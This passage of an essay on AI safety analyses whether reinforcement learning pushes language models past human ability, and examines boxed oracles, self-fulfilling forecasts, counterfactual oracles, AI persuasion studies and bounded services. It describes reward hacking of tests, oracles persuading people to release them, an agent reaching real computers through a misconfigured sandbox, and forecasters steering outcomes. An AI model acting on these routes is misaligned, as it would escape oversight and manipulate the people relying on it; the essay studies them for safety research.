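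The prime numbers also give a rough idea of how strong this incentive is. There are about 400 million ten-digit primes, so a model that knows only that the next number is one of them has a loss of about 20 nats on it. A model that can factor the product, a skill that no human has, has a loss close to zero. But if such a line occurs once in every billion tokens, the skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00000002 nats per token. Almost any small improvement in predicting ordinary English would lower the average by more.

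Yudkowsky and Brandes can therefore both be right. The loss keeps falling as ability rises past the human level, and nothing in its formula marks that level. But the reduction in loss from passing it may be tiny compared with the reduction from modelling ordinary writing better.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to its claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Being a human, like predicting text, has no fixed difficulty, since people could always do it better, so the comparison only makes sense between particular levels of performance. Predicting text nearly perfectly is certainly harder than functioning as a typical person, but predicting it moderately well may not be. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That claim is enough to remove the theoretical basis for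 the ability ceiling, although the ceiling may still roughly describe how far pretraining alone gets in practice.

The output ceiling survives this argument better, because a predictor uses any superhuman skill to predict its authors more accurately. Outcome-based reinforcement learning removes the incentive to write what an author would have written. Suppose human forecasters give 0.8 to every question in some set, and 80% of the events happen. A base model asked for a forecast will tend to write 0.8 because forecasters do. Now suppose System B has learned to use a clue the forecasters missed, which divides the questions into two equal groups, with 95% of the events happening in one and 65% in the other. Forecasts of 0.95 and 0.65 raise B's average score from −0.16 to about −0.14, so training favours them, although no human forecaster would have written them.

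### The best of a thousand attempts

Even without reinforcement learning, a model's best attempt can be far better than its typical one. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, at least one correct solution appears in 1.6% of runs of 16 tries, 12% of runs of 128 and about 64% of runs of 1,024. A developer with enough computing power can therefore get solutions that a base model almost never produces in a single try.

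The developer also has to recognise the correct attempt. A proof checker or a set of software tests can find one success among a thousand failures, so pass@k is a useful measure for proofs and programs. But nobody can check a forecast before the event, and someone who samples 1,024 business plans still has to work out which one is good.

Short answers cause another problem. Every answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right with probability 0.001 on each try, and so would reach 64% at pass@1024. Studies that use large values of $k$ therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the answers.

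The same arithmetic applies to the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe. If each sample has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a malign AI, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 1,024 samples will do so. The risk doesn't grow this way if only the developer is uncertain. The predictor may already have enough information to determine whether such AIs exist in the situation the prompt describes, in which case either all the samples are dangerous or none are.

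### What reinforcement learning adds

Since base models can already solve hard problems occasionally, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes rare successes common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics (with models of up to 32 billion parameters), programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model could solve about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts per problem.

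Given many attempts, a base model can solve more problems than its trained version if training makes it more reliable on some problems and worse on others. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem in 5% of attempts and a hard one in 1%, and reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% on average and the base model solves 3%. With 64 attempts, the trained model still solves only the easy problem, averaging 50%, while the base model averages 72%. Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off in a single run, where the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

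They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. On the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. On two competition problems, it gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most likely ones. This result supports the conclusion that training had mainly selected among solutions the base model could already produce, though two problems are little evidence.

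Distillation, which fine-tunes a base model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the base model's pass@k at every value of $k$. A model that learns by imitation can therefore improve up to its teacher's level, and the teacher needn't be a person. Once developers train on text from AI systems that are better than people at some task, there is no reason to expect even pure imitation to stop at human level on that task.

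The best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more comes from an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what the base model had seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a grammar in which each symbol can expand into one or more short strings. For example, "b" might expand into "dff", which could then contract back into "b". They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of these steps, one expansion or contraction at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and had to contract it to the single symbol it came from, using at most 256 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correctly formatted solution that ended with the right symbol and 0 otherwise.

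The problems came in five levels of difficulty, and the step-by-step solution fitted within 256 tokens only on the easiest. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems, mostly from the easiest level and none from the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve hard problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can contract directly to "a". The researchers knew the grammar, so they could check that these shortcuts were valid. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single contractions by about round 12,500.

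The reinforcement learning problems included none from the two hardest levels, and 60% came from the easiest level. The model therefore seems to have learned shortcuts on problems it sometimes solved and then used them on problems it had almost no chance of solving before.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model only on its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, but then levelled off and wrote many invalid shortcuts. The difference comes from the baseline in the reinforcement learning update, which lets failed attempts make the steps they contain less likely. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. An invalid shortcut that appears in one success and four failures has a total weight of −0.25, so the model becomes less likely to use it. Training only on successes makes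 the same shortcut more likely. Wang and colleagues' proof that reinforcement learning is equivalent to imitating one's own successes applies to the basic algorithm, which has no baseline.

Pretraining still mattered, as the shortcuts emerged early and often when the pretraining data contained long runs of contractions. A control model that had seen a similar share of contractions in shorter runs did much worse. Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an open model about a hundred times larger, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and no training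 problem had required, on seven of the nine circuits where it applied.

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do, and distinguishes three regimes. In the amplification regime, the base model has the necessary skills and sometimes produces a complete solution, so reinforcement learning makes that solution more frequent. In the composition-limited regime, the model has the skills but rarely or never combines them. In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks some of the skills.

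Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 48213 into 82134, and the other adds three to the first digit, turning 48213 into 78213. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, none of them performed a correct sequence that mixed the two. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. One of the two failing models, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 6% after training on 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. Knowing both operations was therefore not enough, because reinforcement learning needed at least a few complete successes to build on.

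A more detailed reward can give training a starting point when complete successes are too rare. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model on one AIME problem that it initially solved about 4% of the time. A pass/fail reward raised the success rate to only 10%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. Partial credit of this kind scores the reasoning as well as the result, so it is not strictly outcome-based training.

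In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles in an invented language, which the model had never solved in 128 attempts. They first rewarded it for the fraction of tests its program passed, then switched to a pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then it quickly learned to solve all of them. In a separate test of transfer, models trained on simulations of bouncing balls did poorly on variants that needed a different kind of idea.

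These findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues mostly studied problems that base models could solve given enough attempts, where training can amplify abilities the model already had. The experiments that found new abilities started from problems the base model almost never solved, and gave it either easier problems or partial credit to learn from. The limit on what a model learns this way depends more on which successes it can reach during training than on what people have written.

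Even pure amplification can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, a base model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the proof. The probability of a correct proof is then about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, too low for any practical amount of sampling to find one. If reinforcement learning raises reliability to 99.5% per step, the probability becomes about 0.7%, or one success in 150 attempts. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a model that only learns to do familiar steps more reliably could still produce proofs that nobody has managed to write.

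### The penalty for drifting from the base model

One way to keep a model close to human text is the KL penalty, which the conditioned predictor plan requires for any reinforcement learning. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities $p$ have moved from the base model's probabilities $p_0$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

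where $x$ is a complete attempt, $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution satisfies $\log p(x) = \log p_0(x) + r(x)/\beta + c$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words,

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret RL with a KL penalty as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which attempts are good. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring attempts, and the base model's variety is lost.

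The trained model can differ greatly from the base model. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 1 multiplies an attempt's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, while a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. If the base model succeeds with probability 0.001, successes have a total weight of $0.001 \times 22{,}026 \approx 22.03$ and failures have a total weight of 0.999. The trained model therefore succeeds with probability $22.03/23.03 \approx 0.96$.

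| Base model's chance of success | After training, $\beta=1$ | After training, $\beta=0.1$ | After training, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.96 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.02 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.000000003 | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is a firm limit, because an attempt that the base model could never write remains impossible at any finite penalty. But a neural network almost never gives a continuation a probability of exactly zero. The formula describes where training would end up if it could search without limit, while in practice the limit comes from sampling. With a success probability of 0.001 and eight attempts per problem, 99.2% of the groups of eight contain no success and teach the model nothing about how to succeed.

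The penalty also preserves the relative probabilities of attempts that earn the same reward. Suppose the base model solves a programming task honestly with probability 0.0001 and cheats the tests with probability 0.001. Both attempts earn a reward of 1, so training multiplies their probabilities by about the same factor, and the trained model still cheats ten times as often as it solves the task. The penalty favours whichever kind of success was more likely under the base model, whether that is a human-like solution or reward hacking.

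Staying close to the base model doesn't guarantee staying close to people either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions people would never take, because in unfamiliar situations it has too little evidence to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those actions. Suppose people never take some action and the base model takes it once in 10,000 cases. A trained model that copies the base model exactly incurs no penalty, but its KL divergence from human behavior is infinite.

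Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of its data. Once something unprecedented happens, a policy can switch to getting nearly the maximum reward, and the KL divergence this requires depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More training data from well-behaved people barely helps. Real models are far from this ideal, so they also ran an experiment. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Its base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's replies. They fixed the total KL divergence allowed over the 256-token conversation.

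With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the reward program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After that, silence added little because the base model predicted that two silent people would stay silent. With 10 nats the teacher did the same thing less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain a behaviour that occurs once in 22,026 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would ignore a student even that often. When a separate language model compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's to those of the 20-nat model 89% of the time.

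By comparison, raising the success rate from 0.001 to 0.96 in the worked example takes only about 6.4 nats. The penalty can therefore allow a very large gain in ability and a very strange change in behaviour for the same number of nats.

Many recent training recipes leave the penalty out. Yue and colleagues left it out of their comparison of algorithms to avoid constraining what the models learned. When they added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, so a weak penalty didn't preserve the base model's range of solutions.

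The formula also works out the best result for each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. In the grammar experiment, training on easier problems changed what the model did on levels it had never trained on. No penalty calculated on the training prompts directly measures that change, so even a small KL divergence during training doesn't show what the model can do elsewhere. A developer who wanted to hold a model at human ability would have to test it on tasks outside the training set.

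### Results beyond the human record

Yue and colleagues note that reinforcement learning systems for Go and Atari video games often found new strategies on their own and surpassed human players. Even a weak Go program that plays against itself always has a winner to learn from, but a language model working on an unsolved problem may never succeed, so it needs easier problems or partial credit to build on.

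A language model that solves a previously unsolved problem has passed the ability ceiling on that problem, because it had no human solution to copy. It is harder to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, and a proof checker can pick out one success among a very large number of failures. In principle, a pretrained model could have found the proof with enough sampling, especially if many agents divided up the search. This is unlikely for proofs with many steps, because small gains in reliability at each step compound into an enormous difference in the chance of success. Reinforcement learning is a very plausible source of those gains, but longer pretraining and better tools can also provide them.

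Sampling helps much less with a task such as choosing which experiment to run, because no program can check which experiment is most informative before somebody runs it. Even if a model chose better than experts, we wouldn't know where the skill came from, because developers change pretraining, reinforcement learning and much else from one model to the next. To isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to compare the same base model with and without it, using the same tools and number of attempts. The grammar experiment does this on a small scale, and it shows that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond anything in its training text. It doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributes to a large model's success on unsolved problems.

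Which explanation is right makes little difference to the conditioned predictor plan. A developer who rewards a model for solving unsolved problems is asking for work beyond any human author, which Hubinger and colleagues advise against. If the predictor view still describes the trained model, reward for superhuman success favours attempts that the base model would attribute to an AI, and that simulated AI might have aims of its own. If the predictor view no longer holds, asking the model to write like a human gives no assurance about how it will behave. In both cases, human ability no longer naturally limits what the model produces, so the developer needs another safeguard.

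## No channel for action

Even if nothing naturally limits a model's ability, a developer can still limit what its output reaches. The third premise is that the output has no way to change the world. This is probably the easiest of the five to believe, because a program that only displays text seems harmless until somebody acts on the text. Unlike the first two premises, this one concerns how people deploy a system rather than how they train it, so a developer can make it true or false in an afternoon.

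### Confined oracles and tools

The premise had two forms in 2012. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an oracle that depends on confinement, or "boxing", which closes every route out of the system except one channel for its answers. The system may have harmful goals, so the box has to hold even if the system looks for a way out.

Karnofsky thought a tool AI would not need to be confined. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argues that calculating the best action and executing it are separate steps, so a programmer can have the program display its results instead of acting on them. Watson, IBM's quiz program, could have shown its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking the top one. Karnofsky suspected, without being very confident, that intelligence always involves scoring options before acting on any of them. If so, programmers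 could always leave out the execution step, and a program without it would have no reason to trick anyone.

Yudkowsky's reply that year focused on the display step. Google Maps can show its result easily because people understand maps. But if a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. A chess computer's move is also hard to explain, since the full reason for it is a search through billions of positions. A tool that makes such results understandable has to choose among many possible explanations, and Yudkowsky asked what standard it would use.

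The obvious standards for choosing an explanation all have problems. Choosing the one that makes the user's beliefs most accurate can favor predictions that come true because the user believes them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program announces that death is near and unavoidable. The patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Choosing the explanation that leads to the best outcome permits false explanations whenever they work better. Under either standard, the display step becomes a search over ways of affecting a person.

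This objection applies only if something selects explanations by their effect on the reader. Nothing does so in Google Maps, because a fixed routine draws the route. In a language model, the same network produces the recommendation and the explanation, and training shapes both. System A's reward depends only on its final number, so outcome training doesn't select its explanations for their effect on readers. But most developers also train their models on people's ratings of answers, which rewards explanations according to how readers react. Karnofsky's two steps are therefore hard to separate in a current model, even when its only output is text.

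A tool may also not stay a tool for long. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described first writing a script that answers a question, and then, once the script was reliable, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Yudkowsky made a related point about ordinary software, noting that a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver because asking would be more trouble than it was worth. People add the execution step because they want the result, and they have more reason to add it as the tool becomes more reliable.

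### What training with tools removes

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) formally compares passive and agentic oracles that have the same capacity to generate responses. A passive oracle draws its answer from the same distribution every time it receives the same question. An agentic oracle can access an environment, such as a set of files or a database, pursue a goal through intermediate steps of its own, or do both. In either case the caller sends a question and gets back an answer, so the caller can't tell from the exchange alone whether anything happened in between.

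A caller can recover from a passive oracle's mistake by asking again, but an oracle that acts on an environment can make the goal permanently unreachable. If a passive oracle is right half the time and the caller can recognise a right answer, ten queries have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of destroying something it can't restore, such as the only copy of a file, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

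The premise still holds after reinforcement learning on text alone. Systems A and B became better at mathematics and forecasting, and A may now surpass the people whose solutions it learned from, but their training connected them only to a scoring program. A short program that runs any command found in A's text would give A an action channel, though A would have had no practice using one, which might limit it at first.

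System C had an action channel in every training episode, so the premise was false before its release. Its developers could make the premise true by removing the terminal and letting C only write suggestions. But C learned to run the tests, read the error and try again, and much of its skill would be useless if it couldn't see the results of its commands. A customer who wants faults repaired will give C access to the project. The premise can still hold in principle for a system trained with tools, but only if people give up most of what they trained it for.

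The premise can also fail by accident. Confinement depends on network settings, and the people who rely on it may be wrong about them. If somebody misconfigures C's sandbox and leaves it connected to the internet, C can reach other people's computers without escaping from anything. Its instructions may still describe everything it sees as part of an exercise.

System A has a wider margin for error, because a model can't use an open network connection if no program executes its text. For a system like C, confinement shouldn't be the only safeguard, because if a connection were left open by mistake, the outcome would depend on how C behaved when it saw evidence that the other computers were real.

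### Answers that make themselves true

A perfectly confined AI could still affect the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle wants to escape and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually cause people to release it. Their evidence that people can be talked into this is slight. It comes from informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle's player persuaded the supervisor surprisingly often.

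Answers can have large effects even if the system has no wish to escape. One commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that people who follow big, complicated plans they don't understand could unknowingly take over the world for somebody. The effect of an answer also depends on who reads it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) describes two players who each search one of two places for a treasure and share it if both choose correctly. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an AI tells only one player where the treasure is, that player gets three quarters on average, but if it tells both, each gets half again. The paper also proves that, in a broad class of contests, public advice good enough to give a defender the best strategy also lets an equally able attacker work out the best attack. The AI in this model only publishes advice, but the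 advice still helps decide who wins.

Forecasts are a particularly awkward case because a forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 4% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. If System B announces 5%, a few nervous customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 5%. If B announces 90%, most customers hurry to get their money out first, and the chance rises to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once people have read them. The table adds two announcements that turn out wrong and gives the average of B's usual score, $-(p-o)^2$.

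| Announced chance of a run | Chance after depositors read it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −0.048 |
| 20% | 8% | −0.088 |
| 60% | 85% | −0.190 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |

There is another accurate forecast between 20% and 60%. At 20% the real chance is below the announced one, and at 60% it is above, so if the reaction changes smoothly, the two must be equal somewhere in between. That forecast is unstable, because announcing a slightly higher number raises the real chance of a run above the number announced. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used an argument of this kind in 1954 to prove that an accurate public prediction exists. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that there are usually several, so an instruction to be accurate doesn't determine the answer.

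Choosing the forecast with the best score isn't a sensible way to settle the matter either. In the table, announcing 5% scores better than announcing 90%, and it is also better for the bank. But suppose the panic were more complete, so that announcing 99% made a run 99% likely. That forecast would score −0.010 on average, about a fifth of the loss from announcing 5%. The score is highest where the outcome is most certain, even if that outcome is the bank's collapse. This is an example of the worry in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* about oracles that simplify the world.

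### When training rewards the choice

A predictor may be able to lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers even though training never rewarded it for doing so. System B is in this position because it was trained only on events that were already over, which its forecasts could not affect. After release, B might face the question about the bank, where announcing 99% would earn the best score if anybody were still scoring it. Training did not settle what B would announce. It may well give a number close to the one it would give if nobody were listening, but that is a guess about how its training generalises.

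Suppose the developers train B on live questions and publish its forecasts while they wait for the results. Suppose also that on questions like the one about the bank, B forecasts 99% in a tenth of its attempts and 5% in the rest. Its average score is −0.0437. The update rule for outcome-based reinforcement learning gives the 99% attempts an average weight of +0.034 and the 5% attempts −0.004. Training makes the 99% forecast more common, and after enough rounds B will almost always give it. B doesn't need a plan to bring down banks for this to happen, just as the model in the two-token corpus needed no foresight to write more $B$s.

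Bank runs are rare, so a forecaster wouldn't learn much from them. But share prices, product sales and opinion polls respond to published forecasts and provide results every day. A forecaster trained on them could learn a general habit of making forecasts that come true because people act on them, and later apply it to a bank.

Live training can select for self-fulfilling forecasts even without reinforcement learning. If a company releases ten versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the smallest error on real events, it favours versions whose forecasts came true because people read them. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the choice between versions to be consequence-blind, like training, and rule out any choice based on errors measured after deployment. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of an action when somebody asks about them. When several announcements would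 each come true if made, their proposal has a separate program around the predictor choose one by rules written in advance.

Training on past events or sealed forecasts removes the reward for the 99% forecast, but a predictor that had somehow acquired an aim of being right would choose that forecast anyway. The lack of an action channel wouldn't prevent this, because the predictor only has to issue the forecast.

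### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes the incentive even for a system with goals. The system answers a question, and with some small probability an "erasure" happens, in which case no person ever sees the answer. An automatic program waits for the event, compares it with the answer and gives the reward. In all other cases the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. If $I_E$ is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity to forecast and $o$ is the oracle's answer, the reward is

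$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning one with an average that is highest when the forecast equals the true expected value. System B's score is an example. Since an answer counts only when nobody reads it, the best answer is the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads it.

For the bank, that answer is 4%. A forecast of 99% would score −0.94 on average in the erased cases, compared with −0.04 for 4%. When depositors do see the forecast, the oracle gets no reward for the panic that a 99% forecast causes. An answer that persuades somebody to release the system also gets no reward, because the system has already shut down without one by the time anybody reads the answer.

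Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased, a company's profit was a fixed number. If it was published, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from the erased cases, and its error on them fell to zero. Its error on the published forecasts did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if no forecast were published. To come true, a published forecast for this company would have had to be 10.5, and 60% of that profit would have been the forecast's own effect.

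Whether 6 or 10.5 is the better answer depends on what the reader wants it for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A flood warning, for example, should describe what happens if nobody listens. The paper also describes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so no real user goes without an answer. Heitzig objects that someone who has read an answer isn't in a world where nobody reads it, and knew that when asking. If a founder asks whether her company will succeed, and her investors will see the same forecast, she gets a number for a situation in which nobody sees it.

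The scheme also has practical drawbacks. The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the automatic program scores the ones they don't. If somebody asks whether a new medical treatment works and the answer is erased, doctors still have to test the treatment, because otherwise the program has no result to score the answer against. The scheme requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate that people will read the second one's answer, and its own best forecast would then include that answer's effects.

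System B's training is already close to this design, since its questions are about past events. A developer who wanted to train it on live questions could keep the forecasts sealed until the results were in. The incentive would stay the same, but no one could use those forecasts in the meantime.

### Short answers and sets of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. The list must be short enough that no combination of answers amounts to a dangerous message. Two oracles that each give half of a ten-bit answer may together send a message that neither could send alone, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

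System A shows how easily a developer can lose this protection. Its final answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, carries just under ten bits. A user who also reads 3,000 tokens of reasoning, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, receives up to about 50,000 bits. Hiding the reasoning would make A's answers less convincing and harder to check. Even an answer chosen from a short list can be self-fulfilling. If an oracle names one company on the list as next week's best investment, buyers may drive up the price of its shares.

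Heitzig's proposal lets an oracle's answers influence people but doesn't let the oracle choose among self-fulfilling answers. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so Heitzig does not object to that influence. The danger is that the system could learn to steer outcomes through any rule it uses to pick among several self-fulfilling answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder's chance of success becomes 10% if the oracle announces 10%, and 90% if it announces 90%. Either announcement would be accurate, so an oracle that chose between them would be making a decision about the founder's life with no basis in the question.

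The oracle would therefore report a set of probabilities. Requiring only that the resulting probability fall within the set is too weak, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% would both pass, and the oracle would again have to choose. Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers settled on any part of it, or none of it, and acted accordingly. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists, so the oracle can report that one without having to choose.

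If the oracle reports an interval, the calculation for the bank is short. The oracle starts with the 4% chance of a run when there is no forecast, computes what the chance would be if it announced that number, and repeats this with each new number until the result stops changing, at 5%. It then reports "between 4% and 5%". If the chance without a forecast were 50%, the same procedure would rise to 90%, and the oracle would report "between 50% and 90%". This shortcut assumes that a higher announcement never makes a run less likely, and that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the numbers in it would individually. The second assumption might fail for real depositors, since vagueness from an expert can itself be alarming.

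The designers still have to choose a rule. Heitzig also describes one that includes every self-fulfilling value, which would give "between 4% and 90%" for the bank. It treats all the possible outcomes alike, but a bank regulator could do almost nothing with so wide a range. Either rule also needs estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes, and only the real announcement produces data. These problems are reasonable to accept because people can inspect a fixed rule in advance, which they can't easily do with a preference that a network picked up in training.

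### How far answers move people

This matters more if people are easy to influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something else, ordinary people moved agreement by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

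The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it for eight hours. This partly supports the low-bandwidth idea, although the restricted AI still moved opinion by roughly ten points. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that current models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

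The models in these studies were set up to persuade. The results show how much a model can influence people through conversation, but they don't show that an oracle would do so. The participants also knew the conversation was about the issue, so the results are weak evidence about a slow, hidden bias in an assistant that people use for other things.

An oracle's user is closer to the participants in these experiments, because the user brings the topic and reads a long answer to form a view. Somebody who asks whether a bank is safe, or whether to release a new AI system, may also know little about the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

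*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because chatbots had been especially persuasive on them before. Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade weakened its effect on every issue, by at least an estimated 2 points. The developer of a persuasion bot can write such a warning because the intent is in the bot's instructions. But nobody could write one for a forecaster that had learned from live scores to make forecasts its readers would then make true, since no one had instructed it to persuade and each forecast would look accurate afterwards.

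## Bounded tasks and resources

The fourth premise is that a developer who gives a system an action channel can still limit how long it runs and how many resources it uses. Drexler's plan for AI services relies on this premise more than the other plans do, because its services may be far more capable than people and may act on the world.

### The argument for bounded services

According to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. People mostly want services, such as a translated document or an engineering design, and they want them soon and at a reasonable price. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and a much more intelligent version needn't have one either. It would have no reason to take over a data centre, because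 doing so would only delay the translation.

Drexler also disputes the assumption that optimising a system harder makes it more dangerous. Making a machine very good at one job takes away what other jobs need, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Suppose an AI system's objective covers only a limited time and area, and penalises resource use and side effects. Optimising the system harder then removes waste, including planning for effects a year later, which uses computing time and adds nothing to the score. A designer can also discourage planning beyond the task by setting the penalty for computing above its actual cost.

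Bounded tasks need a penalty for using resources, even when they have a clear end. Drexler recalls a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made around 1990: a system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The game ends, but the goal doesn't limit how much machinery the system uses to play it. Drexler's own example of a dangerous reinforcement learning system has almost no limits. The system has full access to the internet, and its objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

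Drexler thought it implausible that training a single system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and expected many specialised components instead. That expectation has not held up well, since developers now train one general model on mathematics, programming and conversation, and sell it for all three. An ability that one customer doesn't need costs little when the same model serves millions of others, so developers have little reason to remove it. Drexler also argues that a task can stay narrow even if it requires wide knowledge. A translator has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but still only turns one text into another. With a general model, though, the limits have to come from how people set up each task.

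### Limits on the task, the resources and the credit

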